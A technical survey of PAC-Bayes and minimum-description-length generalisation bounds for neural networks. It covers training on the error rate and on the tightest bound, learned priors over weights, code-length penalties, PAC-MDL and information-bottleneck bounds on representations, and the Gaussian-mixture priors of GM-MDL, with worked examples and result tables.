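Certificates usually bound the error rate, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. A tiny change to the weights almost never changes a predicted label, so the gradient of the error rate is zero almost everywhere. Practitioners usually train on a surrogate loss, such as the bounded cross-entropy, and compute the bound on the error rate afterwards, although the posterior that is best for the surrogate may not be best for the error rate.

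Clerico and colleagues avoid the surrogate by using the noise in the weights. The error rate of one network has no useful gradient, but the probability that a random network makes a mistake changes smoothly with the means and variances. Their method draws weights for all layers except the last. Given those draws, each output is a sum of independent Gaussians and so is itself Gaussian. With two classes, let the correct output have mean M₁ and variance V₁, and the wrong one M₂ and V₂. The probability of a mistake is then

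Φ( (M₂ − M₁) / √(V₁ + V₂) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is 0.159. Raising the correct output's mean to 2.1 lowers it to 0.136, so there is a gradient to follow. For more than two classes there is no such simple formula, but random sampling gives estimates that are right on average.

They tested this on MNIST with a four-layer network and a prior chosen without data. The table gives the final bound on the error rate for each of four training objectives. They computed all four bounds with the Seeger–Maurer form.

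| Bound minimised in training | With a surrogate loss | With the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester | 0.1916 | 0.1446 |
| Quadratic | 0.1594 | 0.1380 |
| Linear, with a trained parameter | 0.1606 | 0.1348 |
| Seeger–Maurer | 0.1495 | 0.1355 |

Training on the error rate lowered the bound in every row. Even the surrogate runs beat the best earlier result for this kind of network, 0.2165 from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, so much of the improvement came from better training settings. With a prior trained on half of the data, the posterior had little left to learn, and the method lowered the bound only from 0.0155 to 0.0144.

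### Training on the tightest bound

Because the Seeger–Maurer form is implicit, early work used looser bounds with an explicit formula, such as McAllester's, as training losses. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the quadratic bound, which also follows from the Seeger–Maurer form and is tighter than McAllester's when the risk is below one quarter.

A gradient does not require an explicit formula. Write p for the training loss, q for the limit on the population risk and k for (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, so that kl(p‖q) = k. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, differentiate both sides of this equation and solve for the change in q:

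dq = [ (ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) − ln(p/q)) dp + dk ] / [ (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q ]

A numerical solver finds q, and the remaining steps are arithmetic. Clerico and colleagues had already used the Seeger–Maurer form as a training loss, and García-Pérez and colleagues credit Germain and colleagues (2009) with a similar formula.

The formula also helps to explain why scaling down the KL term works. Suppose that p is 0.02 and k is 0.051, so q is 0.10. The formula then gives dq = 1.91 dp + 1.13 dk, while McAllester's form gives dp + 1.56 dk. Relative to the data term, McAllester's form therefore gives the divergence 2.6 times as much weight as the tightest bound does. Multiplying McAllester's KL term by 0.38 would make the two gradients point in the same direction.

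García-Pérez and colleagues generalise this argument. The gradient of any objective built from the training loss and the KL divergence is a weighted sum of their two gradients, so multiplying the KL term by the right factor can correct the balance at any given point. In their experiments the best factor was sometimes greater than one, so they call the technique "KL modulating" instead of the usual "KL attenuating".

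The tightest bound is still not always the best training objective. In the table from Clerico and colleagues, the linear bound did slightly better when both bounds used the error rate. García-Pérez and colleagues also found that a looser bound of their own gave better certificates for the error rate when training used cross-entropy. They attribute this to using cross-entropy as a surrogate for the error rate. As a correction, they propose estimating how the error rate changes with the surrogate loss and multiplying the data gradient by that slope.

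### Why ordinary training has no measurable KL divergence

Stochastic gradient descent is already random, because the initial weights and the order of the examples vary between runs. A training algorithm therefore has its own posterior, the distribution of final weights over many runs on the same data. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to this posterior too, and it would describe ordinary training without added noise.

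The divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, is hard to calculate. One training run gives one draw. The prior density P(w) is easy to compute, but Q(w) can't be computed from the draw alone, because it depends on how many other runs would have ended nearby. Repeating the training a hundred times would not help much, because a hundred points are far too few to estimate a density in a million dimensions. Fixing the random seed does not help either, because the posterior is then a single point, whose divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite.

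This is why the methods above choose a Gaussian posterior. The certificate then covers networks with Gaussian noise in their weights, not networks drawn from the distribution that ordinary training produces.

### Learning the prior along with the weights

How well the penalty works depends on its prior, which can also be adjusted during training. In *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, Nowlan and Hinton (1992) penalised each weight by its negative log density under a mixture of Gaussians, and trained the means, widths and proportions of the mixture together with the weights. As the weights gather into clusters, each cluster becomes narrower.

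A prior that matches clusters in the weights can shorten their description a great deal. Suppose that half of the weights are close to 0 and half are close to 1, and that each must be accurate to within about 0.01. The best single Gaussian prior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and each weight then takes 3.9 nats. With a mixture of two Gaussians centred on 0 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.01, a weight takes only the 0.7 nats needed to identify its cluster.

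Blundell and colleagues also tried to train the prior's parameters by gradient descent, but the results were worse than with a fixed prior. They attribute this to the prior having few parameters, which can change much faster than the posterior's many parameters. The prior quickly fits the poor initial weights, and the penalty then discourages them from moving. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the prior shrinks to match, moving the mean of one weight to 0.5 adds 50 nats to the penalty. With a prior standard deviation of 1, it adds 0.125 nats.

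They therefore fixed the mixture before training and chose its widths and proportions using a validation set of 10,000 images. Toure and Stephens still used this kind of mixture in 2026.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with a simpler prior. They centred it on the random initial weights and trained only its variance, using either one variance for the whole network or one per layer. The first stage of training minimised their bound jointly over the posterior, the prior's variances and t. If this stage did not fit the training set completely, a second stage dropped the KL term and continued to train the posterior means with the noise level fixed.

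On CIFAR-10, the version with one variance per layer came within one percentage point in accuracy of the best tuned conventional method for each of five architectures. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 2.2 points worse to 4.9 points better. The comparison favours the conventional methods, because Zhang and colleagues chose those methods' settings on the test set. Their method also needed less tuning. When they raised the batch size from 128 to 2,048, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 4.5 points with ordinary gradient descent and by 0.1 points with theirs.

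These accuracies come without guarantees, because the second stage minimises only the training loss and the bound does not cover the final network, which uses the posterior's means without noise. The generalisation gap was extremely small in the first stage and grew in the second. Dropping the penalty in the second stage let the weights move freely again, which may be one reason their trained prior did less harm than Blundell and colleagues'.

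### The price of a learned prior

A sender who fits the prior to the data must also transmit the prior's parameters. Each parameter takes about ½ ln n nats, where n is the number of examples, so 20 layer variances take about 108 nats for 50,000 examples. With λ = 1, this adds about 0.002 to J(Q).

In a bound, the price comes from a union bound over priors, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem makes it explicit. For a prior with k trained parameters, it adds a correction of about

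k/(t₁n) · (1 + a logarithm)

where t₁ is the smallest permitted value of t. The logarithm grows slowly with the number of weights. With their setting of t₁ = 0.5 and 50,000 examples, 20 layer variances would add 0.04 nats to the bound even if the bracket were as large as 50. If the prior also had ten million trained means, the correction would be at least 400 nats, so learning them is as impractical here as choosing them from a grid.

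The theorem also assumes that the constant K is known, but Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the training data by sampling networks from the prior. The number that training minimises is therefore an estimate.

### Code length against L1 and L2 penalties

Abudy and colleagues counted the bits in each weight directly, without a Gaussian posterior. They compared this code length with the two standard penalties, L1 (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares). They object to the standard penalties because a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its later digits. In principle, a network could store its whole training set in one weight.

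Their six tasks were to predict the next symbol in strings from artificial languages. For each task, they had a small recurrent network that predicts with exactly the right probabilities. They put it in the starting population of a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to networks and keeps those with the lowest loss. This tested whether the algorithm would keep the correct network or replace it under each loss. The table shows how far the final network's cross-entropy on test strings was above the theoretical optimum.

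| Task | Correct network (bits) | Network selected by code length (bits) | Code length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then as many b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| a's, b's and c's in equal numbers | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
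| Addition formulas | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

Code length did best on every task. The other losses selected networks that overfitted, meaning they fitted the training strings better than the true probabilities do. Many also gave probability zero to symbols that occurred in the test strings, which made their cross-entropy infinite, so Abudy and colleagues had to smooth the predictions to get the percentages in the table.

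The code length penalty can also oversimplify a network. On the task with two kinds of bracket, it replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a slightly wrong 327-bit one, because the smaller network saved more bits on weights than it lost in fit to that training set. When the algorithm could change only the weights, the penalty kept a perfect 490-bit network for the same task, while the L1 and L2 networks were 2.8% and 11.2% above the optimum.

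The experiments by Abudy and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that the advantage is independent of the optimisation algorithm. They never trained on code length with gradient descent, because the code length of weights written as fractions has no gradient. They used gradient descent with L1, L2 and no penalty on three tasks, again starting from correct networks, and all three settings moved the networks away from the correct solution. On the task with one kind of bracket, the test loss ended 5.0% above the optimum with L1, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% without a penalty. Both penalties had a coefficient of 1 in these runs. Practitioners normally tune this coefficient, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage.

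### A mixture prior for transformers

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) offers a description length that gradient descent can minimise, and applies it to transformers. The loss is the ELBO with a mixture of Gaussians as the prior for each group of weights, and training adjusts the mixtures along with the posterior.

They prove that the best value of this loss approaches that of a universal two-part code, up to a constant, as the transformer grows. The proof constructs a transformer that simulates a general-purpose computer and stores the program in the embeddings of extra input tokens. In the unused space after the program, the posterior equals the prior, so that space takes no bits. The divergence between the posterior and the prior is therefore the length of the program plus a constant. Adding layers or program space does not lengthen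 the description, because all layers share the same weights and the number of prior parameters does not grow with the program space.

This theorem is about the lowest possible loss, which training may not reach. To test this, Shaw and colleagues trained transformers to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Transformers usually fail at this task when the strings are longer than those in training. They compared random initial weights with weights they built by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformers.

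| Initial weights | Training loss | KL divergence (bits) | Cross-entropy on training data (bits) | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cross-entropy only | – | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Cross-entropy plus KL | 2,800,000 | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Cross-entropy plus KL | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The loss ranks the solutions correctly. The hand-built network's total description length is about 3,000 times shorter than the trained network's, and it is the only one that works on longer strings. But starting from random weights, the standard optimiser did not find a similar network. Adding the description length to the loss raised accuracy on longer strings by only four points, to little better than guessing.

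A PAC-Bayes bound also cannot guarantee the accuracy on longer strings, because those strings come from a different distribution than the training data. A short description coincided with the right rule on this task, but no theorem in this family guarantees that it will.

Some search methods can find short solutions from random initialisation. Lan and colleagues (2022) used genetic search with a code length penalty to find several of the correct networks that Abudy and colleagues used. But those networks take a few hundred bits to describe, and genetic search is far too slow for networks with millions of weights.

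Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller, two-layer network trained to reproduce its input. This network also ended with a much higher loss when training started from random weights than when it started from hand-built ones. In the hand-built solution, the weights sat on several narrow peaks in the prior. From a random start, the prior collapsed into a single broad peak, and the weights never formed clusters. Blundell and colleagues' explanation would fit this result. Random initial weights usually come from a single broad distribution, and a prior that adapts to them early puts no pressure on the weights to separate.

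## How can the guarantee be stated for representations instead of weights?

Blum and Langford (2003) bounded the generalisation gap using the code length of the predicted labels rather than that of the weights. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski later adapted this bound to representations.

### A bound from predicted labels

Blum and Langford's PAC-MDL bound, which Sefidgaran and colleagues restate, takes the form of a game between a sender and a receiver. Both have the inputs of n training examples and n test examples, in an agreed order that does not reveal which are which. Only the sender knows the training labels. The sender transmits a string σ, which the receiver decodes into a predicted label for each of the 2n inputs. Suppose a of these predictions are wrong on the training examples and b are wrong on the test examples.

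For any one string, the a + b errors sit at fixed places in the pool. The examples are independent draws from one source, so every division of the pool into two halves is equally likely. The probability that at least b of the errors land in the test half is given by the *bucket function*:

Bucket(n, a, b) = Σ C(n, c) · C(n, a + b − c) / C(2n, a + b), with the sum over c from b to a + b

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. With 100 examples in each half and ten errors in the pool, at least eight of them land in the test half with probability 0.05, and all ten with probability 0.0008.

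The sender chooses σ after seeing the training labels, so the inequality must hold for every string at once. As in the Occam bound, a prior Q over strings divides up the failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every σ, the number of test errors is at most the largest b for which

Bucket(n, a, b) ≥ Q(σ)δ

If there are no training errors and b test errors, the bucket function is at most 2^(−b), because each error has at most an even chance of landing in the test half. The test error rate for a string of |σ| bits is then at most (|σ| + log₂(1/δ))/n, so each extra bit raises the limit by one test error.

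### Why the prior may depend on the pool

The prior over representations has to meet a weaker condition than a prior over weights, which must be independent of the examples in the bound. It can depend on the pool of examples but not on which half each example is in, because the only randomness in the proof is the division of that fixed pool into halves.

This handles the threshold task for which Livni and Moran proved that fixed priors over weights fail. A threshold can divide 200 pooled numbers in at most 201 ways, so a uniform code for the labels takes 7.7 bits, however large the range of possible numbers. With 100 training examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the test error rate is below 12%.

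For the second half of the pool, Sefidgaran and colleagues use a *ghost sample*, an imaginary set of n examples that appears only in the proof. The model is not trained on these examples, so its expected error on them equals its expected population risk.

They also replace the length of the string with a KL divergence. If R is the expected divergence, in nats, between the distribution of the 2n predicted labels and a prior, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(2R/n). The prior must not change when training example i and ghost example i are swapped. This bound recovers a classical result about the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Such a class can label the pool in at most (2en/d)^d ways. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, a uniform prior over those labellings gives a divergence of at most 86 nats, so the expected gap is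 at most 0.13.

However, predicted labels make a poor regulariser because they also have to fit the data, so shortening their description can directly raise the training error. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore turned to two-part models, in which an encoder computes a representation and a decoder predicts the label from it. The encoder can then keep the generalisation gap small while the decoder keeps the training error small.

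### The information bottleneck and its critics

An older principle for such models is the *information bottleneck* of Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (2000). Write X for the input, Y for the label and U for the representation. The method looks for the encoder that maximises

I(U; Y) − β · I(U; X)

where I is mutual information. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalises information about the input. There is a coding argument for the penalty. For long blocks of inputs, about I(U; X) bits per input are enough to describe representations with the same statistics as the encoder's. Many researchers took this to mean that a small I(U; X) leads to good generalisation.

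Sefidgaran and colleagues collect several objections to that belief. The mutual information I(U; X) stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of the representations, so an encoder that puts cats on the left and dogs on the right has the same I(U; X) as one that scrambles those positions so that only a very complex decoder can separate the animals. I(U; X) can also be infinite when the encoder is deterministic and its outputs are continuous, as in most ordinary networks.

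The mutual information I(U; X) between the representation and the input does not have to shrink when the generalisation gap does. In a threshold task where both labels are equally common and the representation is the predicted label, the gap goes to zero as the training set grows, but I(U; X) approaches one bit.

An early bound based on I(U; X), by Vera and colleagues (2018), contains a term proportional to the number of possible representations divided by √n. Sixty-four binary coordinates allow 1.8 × 10^19 representations, while √n is 224 for 50,000 examples, so the bound is too loose to give a useful guarantee in this case.

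Yang and colleagues point to a more basic flaw in the classical criterion, which treats the encoder as fixed even though it is learned in training. Suppose an encoder outputs the memorised label for each training image and a blank for every other image. Its output on new images is always blank, so I(U; X) is zero, yet the network has learned nothing that transfers.

Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) responded by adding a term for the mutual information between the encoder and the training set. Yang and colleagues regard the result as the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the information bottleneck. But Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that the "constants" in the bound contain further entropy terms, so the bound depends on the full entropies of the representation and of the encoder's weights.

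### Symmetric priors and MDL(Q)

Sefidgaran and colleagues pool the training set with a ghost sample and describe all 2n representations. Their prior Q is a joint distribution over these representations. It may depend on the 2n inputs, their labels and even the trained encoder, but it must be *symmetric*, meaning that exchanging representations between examples with the same label leaves their joint probability unchanged. For example, the prior may use different distributions for cats and dogs, but not for cats in the training set and cats in the ghost sample.

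The proof exchanges only the representations computed by the encoder and leaves the examples in place, because the decoder was also learned from the training set. Exchanging whole examples would change the training set and therefore the decoder.

The description length is the expected divergence

MDL(Q) = E[ KL( P(U, U′ | X, X′, encoder) ‖ Q ) ]

where U and U′ are the representations of the training inputs X and the ghost inputs X′. The average is over both samples and the randomness of training.

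MDL(Q) detects the memorising encoder. In each class, about half of the pooled representations are blank, and these are exactly the ghost half. A symmetric prior must give every arrangement of blanks within a class the same probability, so encoding the actual arrangement takes about one bit per example, or 2n bits in all. The bounds below show that this is enough to make the guarantee vacuous, as it should be for a network that has only memorised.

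### The two bounds

For a task with K classes, the 2023 theorem states that

expected gap ≤ 2√( (2 · MDL(Q) + K + 2) / n )

with MDL(Q) in nats. (The 2025 paper quotes this bound without the leading 2, which makes the older result look twice as tight as it is.)

The bound that Sefidgaran and colleagues proved in 2025 compares the two error rates through a different function. Let h(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x), the entropy of a coin with bias x, and let

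h_D(x, y) = 2h((x + y)/2) − h(x) − h(y)

For at least ten training examples,

E[ h_D(ghost error, training error) ] ≤ (MDL(Q) + log n)/n + a correction for labels

All logarithms must have the same base, and base 2 gives bits. A companion theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It replaces the average divergence with the divergence for the actual samples and encoder, and replaces log n with log(n/δ).

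The proof combines the change of measure from PAC-Bayes with Blum and Langford's counting.

1. Replace the real representations with a draw from Q. By the change-of-measure inequality, this adds MDL(Q).
2. Under Q, representations within a class are interchangeable. The decoder treats each one separately, so its predictions are interchangeable too, whatever its weights are. An error on a cat is as likely to fall in the ghost half as in the training half.
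3. Count the splits. If the pool contains V errors, the probability that j of them fall in the ghost half is roughly exp(−n · h_D(j/n, (V − j)/n)), with h_D in nats. This is one term of the bucket function in another form.
4. Average exp(n · h_D) over the splits. Very uneven splits have large values but small probabilities, and the average is at most n. Its logarithm is the log n in the bound.

Step 2 is exact only if both halves contain the same number of examples of each class. The correction for labels covers the examples that have no partner in the other half.

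The newer bound is tighter near zero for the same reason that the Seeger–Maurer form is tighter than McAllester's. The 2023 proof controls only the difference between the two error rates, which gives a square root, while h_D also accounts for the smaller variance of error rates near zero. In bits, h_D(x, 0) is at least x, so with no training errors the expected population risk is at most (MDL(Q) + log₂ n)/n plus the correction. In general, h_D(x, y) is only guaranteed to be at least (x − y)², which gives a square root again.

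Sefidgaran and colleagues call the correction negligible because the mismatch between the two sets of labels is of order √(K/n). Their numerical check used a training error of 5%, but the correction matters more at zero training error. With 50,000 examples in ten equally common classes, the typical mismatch is 0.76% of the examples. If MDL(Q)/n is 0.02 bits, the correction raises the limit on the population risk from about 2% to about 5%.

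Neither bound includes a term for the decoder. The decoder can be arbitrarily large because it cannot memorise individual training examples if their representations hardly differ from those of other examples in the class. However, this also means that the bounds are no tighter for a simple decoder. For example, a decoder that ignores its input and guesses has an expected generalisation gap of zero, but its bound is the same as any other decoder's.

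### How small does MDL(Q) have to be?

MDL(Q) covers 2n representations but the bounds divide it by n, so they include twice the average divergence per representation. The table gives the limits on population risk when the training error is zero, without the label terms and log n. The linear form uses h_D(x, 0) ≥ x, and the exact form solves for x.

| Average divergence per representation | 2023 bound | 2025 bound, linear | 2025 bound, exact |
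|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 bits | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 bits | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 bits | vacuous | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 bits | vacuous | vacuous | 0.71 |
| 1 bit | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous |

The 2023 bound becomes vacuous at 0.09 bits per representation, the linear form at half a bit and the exact form at one bit.

Half a bit is very little for a whole vector. Suppose the encoder adds Gaussian noise to its output, and the prior for each class is a Gaussian with the same standard deviation around the class's centre. The divergence stays below half a bit only if the output, before noise, is typically within 0.83 standard deviations of that centre. Over the 64 coordinates that Sefidgaran and colleagues used, this allows about 0.1 standard deviations per coordinate, so the noise must hide nearly all the differences between one cat and another.

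The prior must also depend on the label. A representation that identifies one of ten equally common classes carries at least 3.3 bits about its input, and if a single prior codes every representation separately, the code length includes all of those bits. With a separate prior for each class, the average divergence on new examples is still at least I(U; X | Y), the information the representation carries about the input beyond its class. For priors of this kind, the new quantity is therefore closer to the information bottleneck than the criticism of mutual information suggests.

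Even the best symmetric prior gives a bound well above the true error. Suppose a network predicts deterministically, makes no training errors and misclassifies 10% of new examples, with the errors spread evenly over the classes. About 5% of the pool is then misclassified, all of it in the ghost half. A symmetric prior has to allow for errors anywhere in each class, so describing their positions takes about 2h(0.05) = 0.57 bits per training example. Any representation that determines the predictions takes at least as many bits. The exact form of the newer bound then gives 47% at best, or about 9% for a network with a true error of 1%.

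Neither paper reports a value of MDL(Q) for a trained network. The appendices to the 2023 paper give accuracies, and the 2025 paper plots its bounds against assumed values of MDL(Q)/n. Its claim that the bounds are not vacuous therefore depends on MDL(Q)/n falling in the required range, and whether any useful classifier achieves this is unknown. Measuring the ghost half of MDL(Q) with a label-dependent prior would also require fresh labelled examples, which could instead be used to compute an ordinary test-set bound.

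### Deterministic encoders and lossy descriptions

Most networks add no noise to their representations. For a deterministic encoder with continuous outputs, the divergence from any prior with a density is infinite. The prior could put all its probability on the outputs that occur in the pool, but symmetry then requires equal probability for every arrangement of those outputs within a class. With 10,000 different outputs per class, the divergence is about 12 bits per representation.

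The remedy is to describe the representations only approximately. Sefidgaran and colleagues give an example with an input X between 0 and 1. The encoder outputs −1 + X/5 if X is below 0.5, and 1 + X/5 if it is above. The outputs form two narrow clusters, but each output determines its input exactly, so I(U; X) is infinite. Rounding every output to the centre of its cluster moves it by no more than 0.05 and leaves one bit of information about X. If the label is which half of the interval X falls in, the rounded outputs take zero bits to describe under a label-dependent prior.

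This fits the experimental evidence that Sefidgaran and colleagues cite from Geiger and Koch (2019), in which generalisation was associated with *geometric compression* (the clustering of representations around a few centres) and not with mutual information.

The *lossy* bound uses the MDL(Q) of a coarser encoder, such as one made by adding noise to the weights or outputs. The decoder in use still receives the exact representations, so the bound adds a term ε, which limits how much the original model's expected gap can exceed the gap with the coarser encoder. More noise lowers MDL(Q) and usually raises ε.

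Two difficulties return with ε. First, the comparison uses the trained decoder, so the guarantee depends on the decoder again. If the decoder has memorised training examples through tiny differences within a cluster, rounding removes those differences and ε is large. Second, ε is a difference between generalisation gaps, so nobody can compute it from the training set alone.

### Priors that are almost symmetric

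A prior fitted to the training representations usually breaks the symmetry slightly, because it depends on one half of the pool and not the other. Sefidgaran and colleagues offer two extensions for this case. In one, a differentially private procedure chooses the prior, and the penalty has the same form as the one Dziugaite and Roy derived for priors over weights.

The other extension assumes that an exchange within a class changes the prior's probability by a factor of at most e^s, except with probability q. In nats, the log n in the bound then becomes

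ln( q · e^(2n) + n · e^s )

If q is zero, this adds only s nats, which is harmless after division by n. But a nonzero q has to be extremely small. With 50,000 examples and q equal to one in a million, the expression is about 99,986 nats, or 2.0 per training example, and the bound is vacuous. The result therefore helps when violations are certain to stay small, but hardly at all when rare large ones can occur. This limitation matters for the Gaussian mixture priors that the 2025 paper trains alongside the network.

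### A description of what?

Yang and colleagues object that MDL(Q) does not directly measure the description length of the model, and its definition supports their objection. The prior may depend on the trained encoder, so the coding scheme assumes that the receiver already has the encoder, and a message of MDL(Q) bits would not be enough to rebuild the network. They propose using the prequential regret instead, which is the number of extra bits a prequential code needs compared with coding the labels using the final network.

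The objection leaves the theorems intact, but it weakens the claim by Sefidgaran and colleagues that MDL(Q) reflects the simplicity of the encoder. However complex the encoder's weights are, MDL(Q) is low when the encoder maps new cats to where it mapped the training cats, which is already most of what it means for a classifier to generalise.

Yang and colleagues show that the mutual information between the encoder and the training inputs is at most the expected code length of the weights, if the weights have finite precision. The same bound applies to the term that Kawaguchi and colleagues added to the information bottleneck. A network whose weights have a short code therefore has a small encoder term, but a small MDL(Q) implies nothing about the code length of the weights.

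## How is a prior over representations learned during training?

Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that bounds on weights make poor regularisers because a training run gives only one draw from the distribution of weights. Representations are easier to work with because every batch contains many of them. With a batch of 128 images and 64-dimensional representations, one training step yields 128 points in 64 dimensions, but only one weight vector in perhaps millions of dimensions.

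In the methods below, the encoder maps each input x to a mean μ_x and a standard deviation σ_x for every coordinate, and the representation of x is drawn from the Gaussian with these parameters. The divergence of this Gaussian from a Gaussian prior has the same closed form as for a noisy weight, summed over the coordinates.

### The variational information bottleneck

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the information bottleneck usable for training deep networks. The two mutual informations in its objective are too hard to compute in general, so they replaced each with a bound. The average log probability that the decoder gives to the correct label is a lower bound on I(U; Y), up to a constant. For I(U; X), they chose a prior r over representations. The average divergence of the encoder's Gaussians from r is an upper bound on I(U; X),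 and it exceeds I(U; X) by the divergence of the average Gaussian from r, just as a fixed prior over weights falls short of the oracle prior. Training minimises the average over examples of

−log q(y | u) + β · KL(P(U | x) ‖ r)

where q is the decoder, y the correct label and u a draw from the encoder's Gaussian. This is the *variational information bottleneck* (VIB). Its prior is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and never changes.

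On MNIST, with 256 coordinates and β = 0.001, VIB had a test error of 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without a regulariser and 1.34% with dropout. When β was much smaller, the encoder reduced its noise almost to zero and the network overfitted. When β was above about 0.01, the error rose sharply, because the representations then carried less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

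A fixed prior of this kind is symmetric, so the bounds on MDL(Q) apply to VIB unchanged. However, they are no use here, because they become vacuous at one bit, and Alemi and colleagues got their best results when the divergence was roughly 10 to 100 bits per image.

Part of the description length comes from the shape of the prior. Representations of different classes must be in different places for the decoder to distinguish them, but a standard Gaussian assigns the highest density near the origin, whatever the class. If a class forms a cluster three standard deviations from the origin, and its noise has the same variance as the prior, each of its representations takes 4.5 nats to encode, compared with none under a prior centred on the cluster.

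### A prior for each class

The conditional entropy bottleneck of Fischer and Alemi (2020) already had a prior that depends on the label. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the method represented that prior with a neural network.

In 2023, Sefidgaran and colleagues proposed a simpler version, the *category-dependent VIB* (CDVIB), which gives each class its own M Gaussians. For each image in a batch, the method finds the Gaussian of the image's class with the smallest divergence, uses that divergence as the penalty, and then moves that Gaussian slightly towards the image's representation. In their experiment with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and M = 5, CDVIB improved both test accuracy and the generalisation gap by about 2.5% compared with VIB.

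The penalty leaves out the part of the description that tells a receiver who knows only the class which of the five Gaussians the sender used. That takes 2.3 bits if all five are equally common and fewer otherwise. All the Gaussians also start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so at first nothing distinguishes them.

### The Gaussian mixture method

GM-MDL, a 2025 method by Sefidgaran and colleagues, deals with both problems by giving each class one mixture of Gaussians as its prior. They chose a mixture because the prior with the smallest total divergence from a set of distributions is their average, and an average of Gaussians is a mixture of Gaussians. An exact average would need one component for each training image, but they used 20 per class, each with its own mean, variances and weight. With 64 coordinates and ten classes, this gives 25,800 adjustable numbers.

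1. **Initialisation.** All components of a class start with equal weight. The method passes a large batch through the untrained encoder and picks one encoder mean from each class at random as that class's first centre. For each further centre it takes a new batch and picks a mean with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre. This rule, known as k-means++, spreads the centres out.
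2. **Responsibilities.** For each image in a training batch, the method calculates how well every component of the image's class describes its representation. Component m, with weight α_m, gets the responsibility γ_m = α_m · exp(−KL_m) / Σ α_k · exp(−KL_k), where KL_m is the divergence of the encoder's Gaussian from that component.
3. **Component updates.** Setting derivatives to zero gives the best new parameters in closed form. A component's new mean is the average of the encoder means, weighted by responsibility. Its new variance is the weighted average of σ_x² plus the squared distance between μ_x and the component's current mean. Its new weight is its share of the class's total responsibility.
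4. **Moving averages.** The components move only a little way towards these values, by 1% for the means and weights and 0.05% for the variances. The method also adds Gaussian noise to the means and variances, so that the prior depends less on the training data.
5. **Penalty.** Each image adds −ln Σ α_m · exp(−KL_m) to the loss, multiplied by β. The encoder and decoder then take an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy plus this penalty.

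Steps 2 and 3 resemble the EM algorithm, the usual way to fit a mixture to a fixed set of points. Here the method fits the mixture to Gaussians, which change after every step because the encoder is training at the same time.

The slow updates may also keep the prior from fitting the poor early representations, as Blundell and colleagues' learned prior fitted the initial weights.

### One update in numbers

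Suppose that a representation has one coordinate and a class has two equally weighted components, centred at −1 and +1. All variances are 1. The batch contains one image of this class, with an encoder mean of 0.8.

The divergences are 1.8²/2 = 1.62 nats from the first component and 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats from the second. Since exp(−1.62) = 0.198 and exp(−0.02) = 0.980, the responsibilities are 0.17 and 0.83. The penalty is −ln(0.099 + 0.490) = 0.53 nats.

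This penalty is an upper bound on the divergence from the mixture. The divergence itself has no closed form, but numerical integration gives 0.26 nats in this example. In their experiments, Sefidgaran and colleagues averaged the upper bound with an estimate from below, which gives 0.28 nats here.

Without the added noise, the first centre moves from −1 to −0.982 and the second from +1 to +0.998. With a single image, the responsibility cancels out of the weighted average, so both centres move towards 0.8, and the component with less responsibility moves further because it starts further away. This could matter on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where a batch of 128 contains on average 1.3 images per class. When a batch contains a given class, it contains exactly one image of that class about half the time. All 20 components then move 1% of the way towards the same point, which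 brings them closer together. The 2023 rule does not have this effect, because it moves a Gaussian only if that Gaussian was the closest one to some image in the batch.

The penalty also moves the encoder mean. In this example, it pulls the mean towards 0 instead of the nearer centre at +1, because two components this close act as a single broad one. With equal weights and unit variances, the penalty favours two separate clusters only if the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With centres at −3 and +3, it would pull an encoder mean of 2.8 towards +3.

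If a class divides equally between two distant clusters, each representation needs at least one bit to identify its cluster. The 2025 bound is already vacuous at one bit per representation. The mixture can describe a class with several equally common subgroups, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for such a class unless the description is lossy.

The experiments used a lossy description. Before calculating the penalty, the method adds noise with a standard deviation of at least 2 to each of the 64 coordinates, so small differences within a cluster don't affect the penalty. Sefidgaran and colleagues report that the version without this noise was more accurate than VIB and CDVIB but less accurate than the lossy version.

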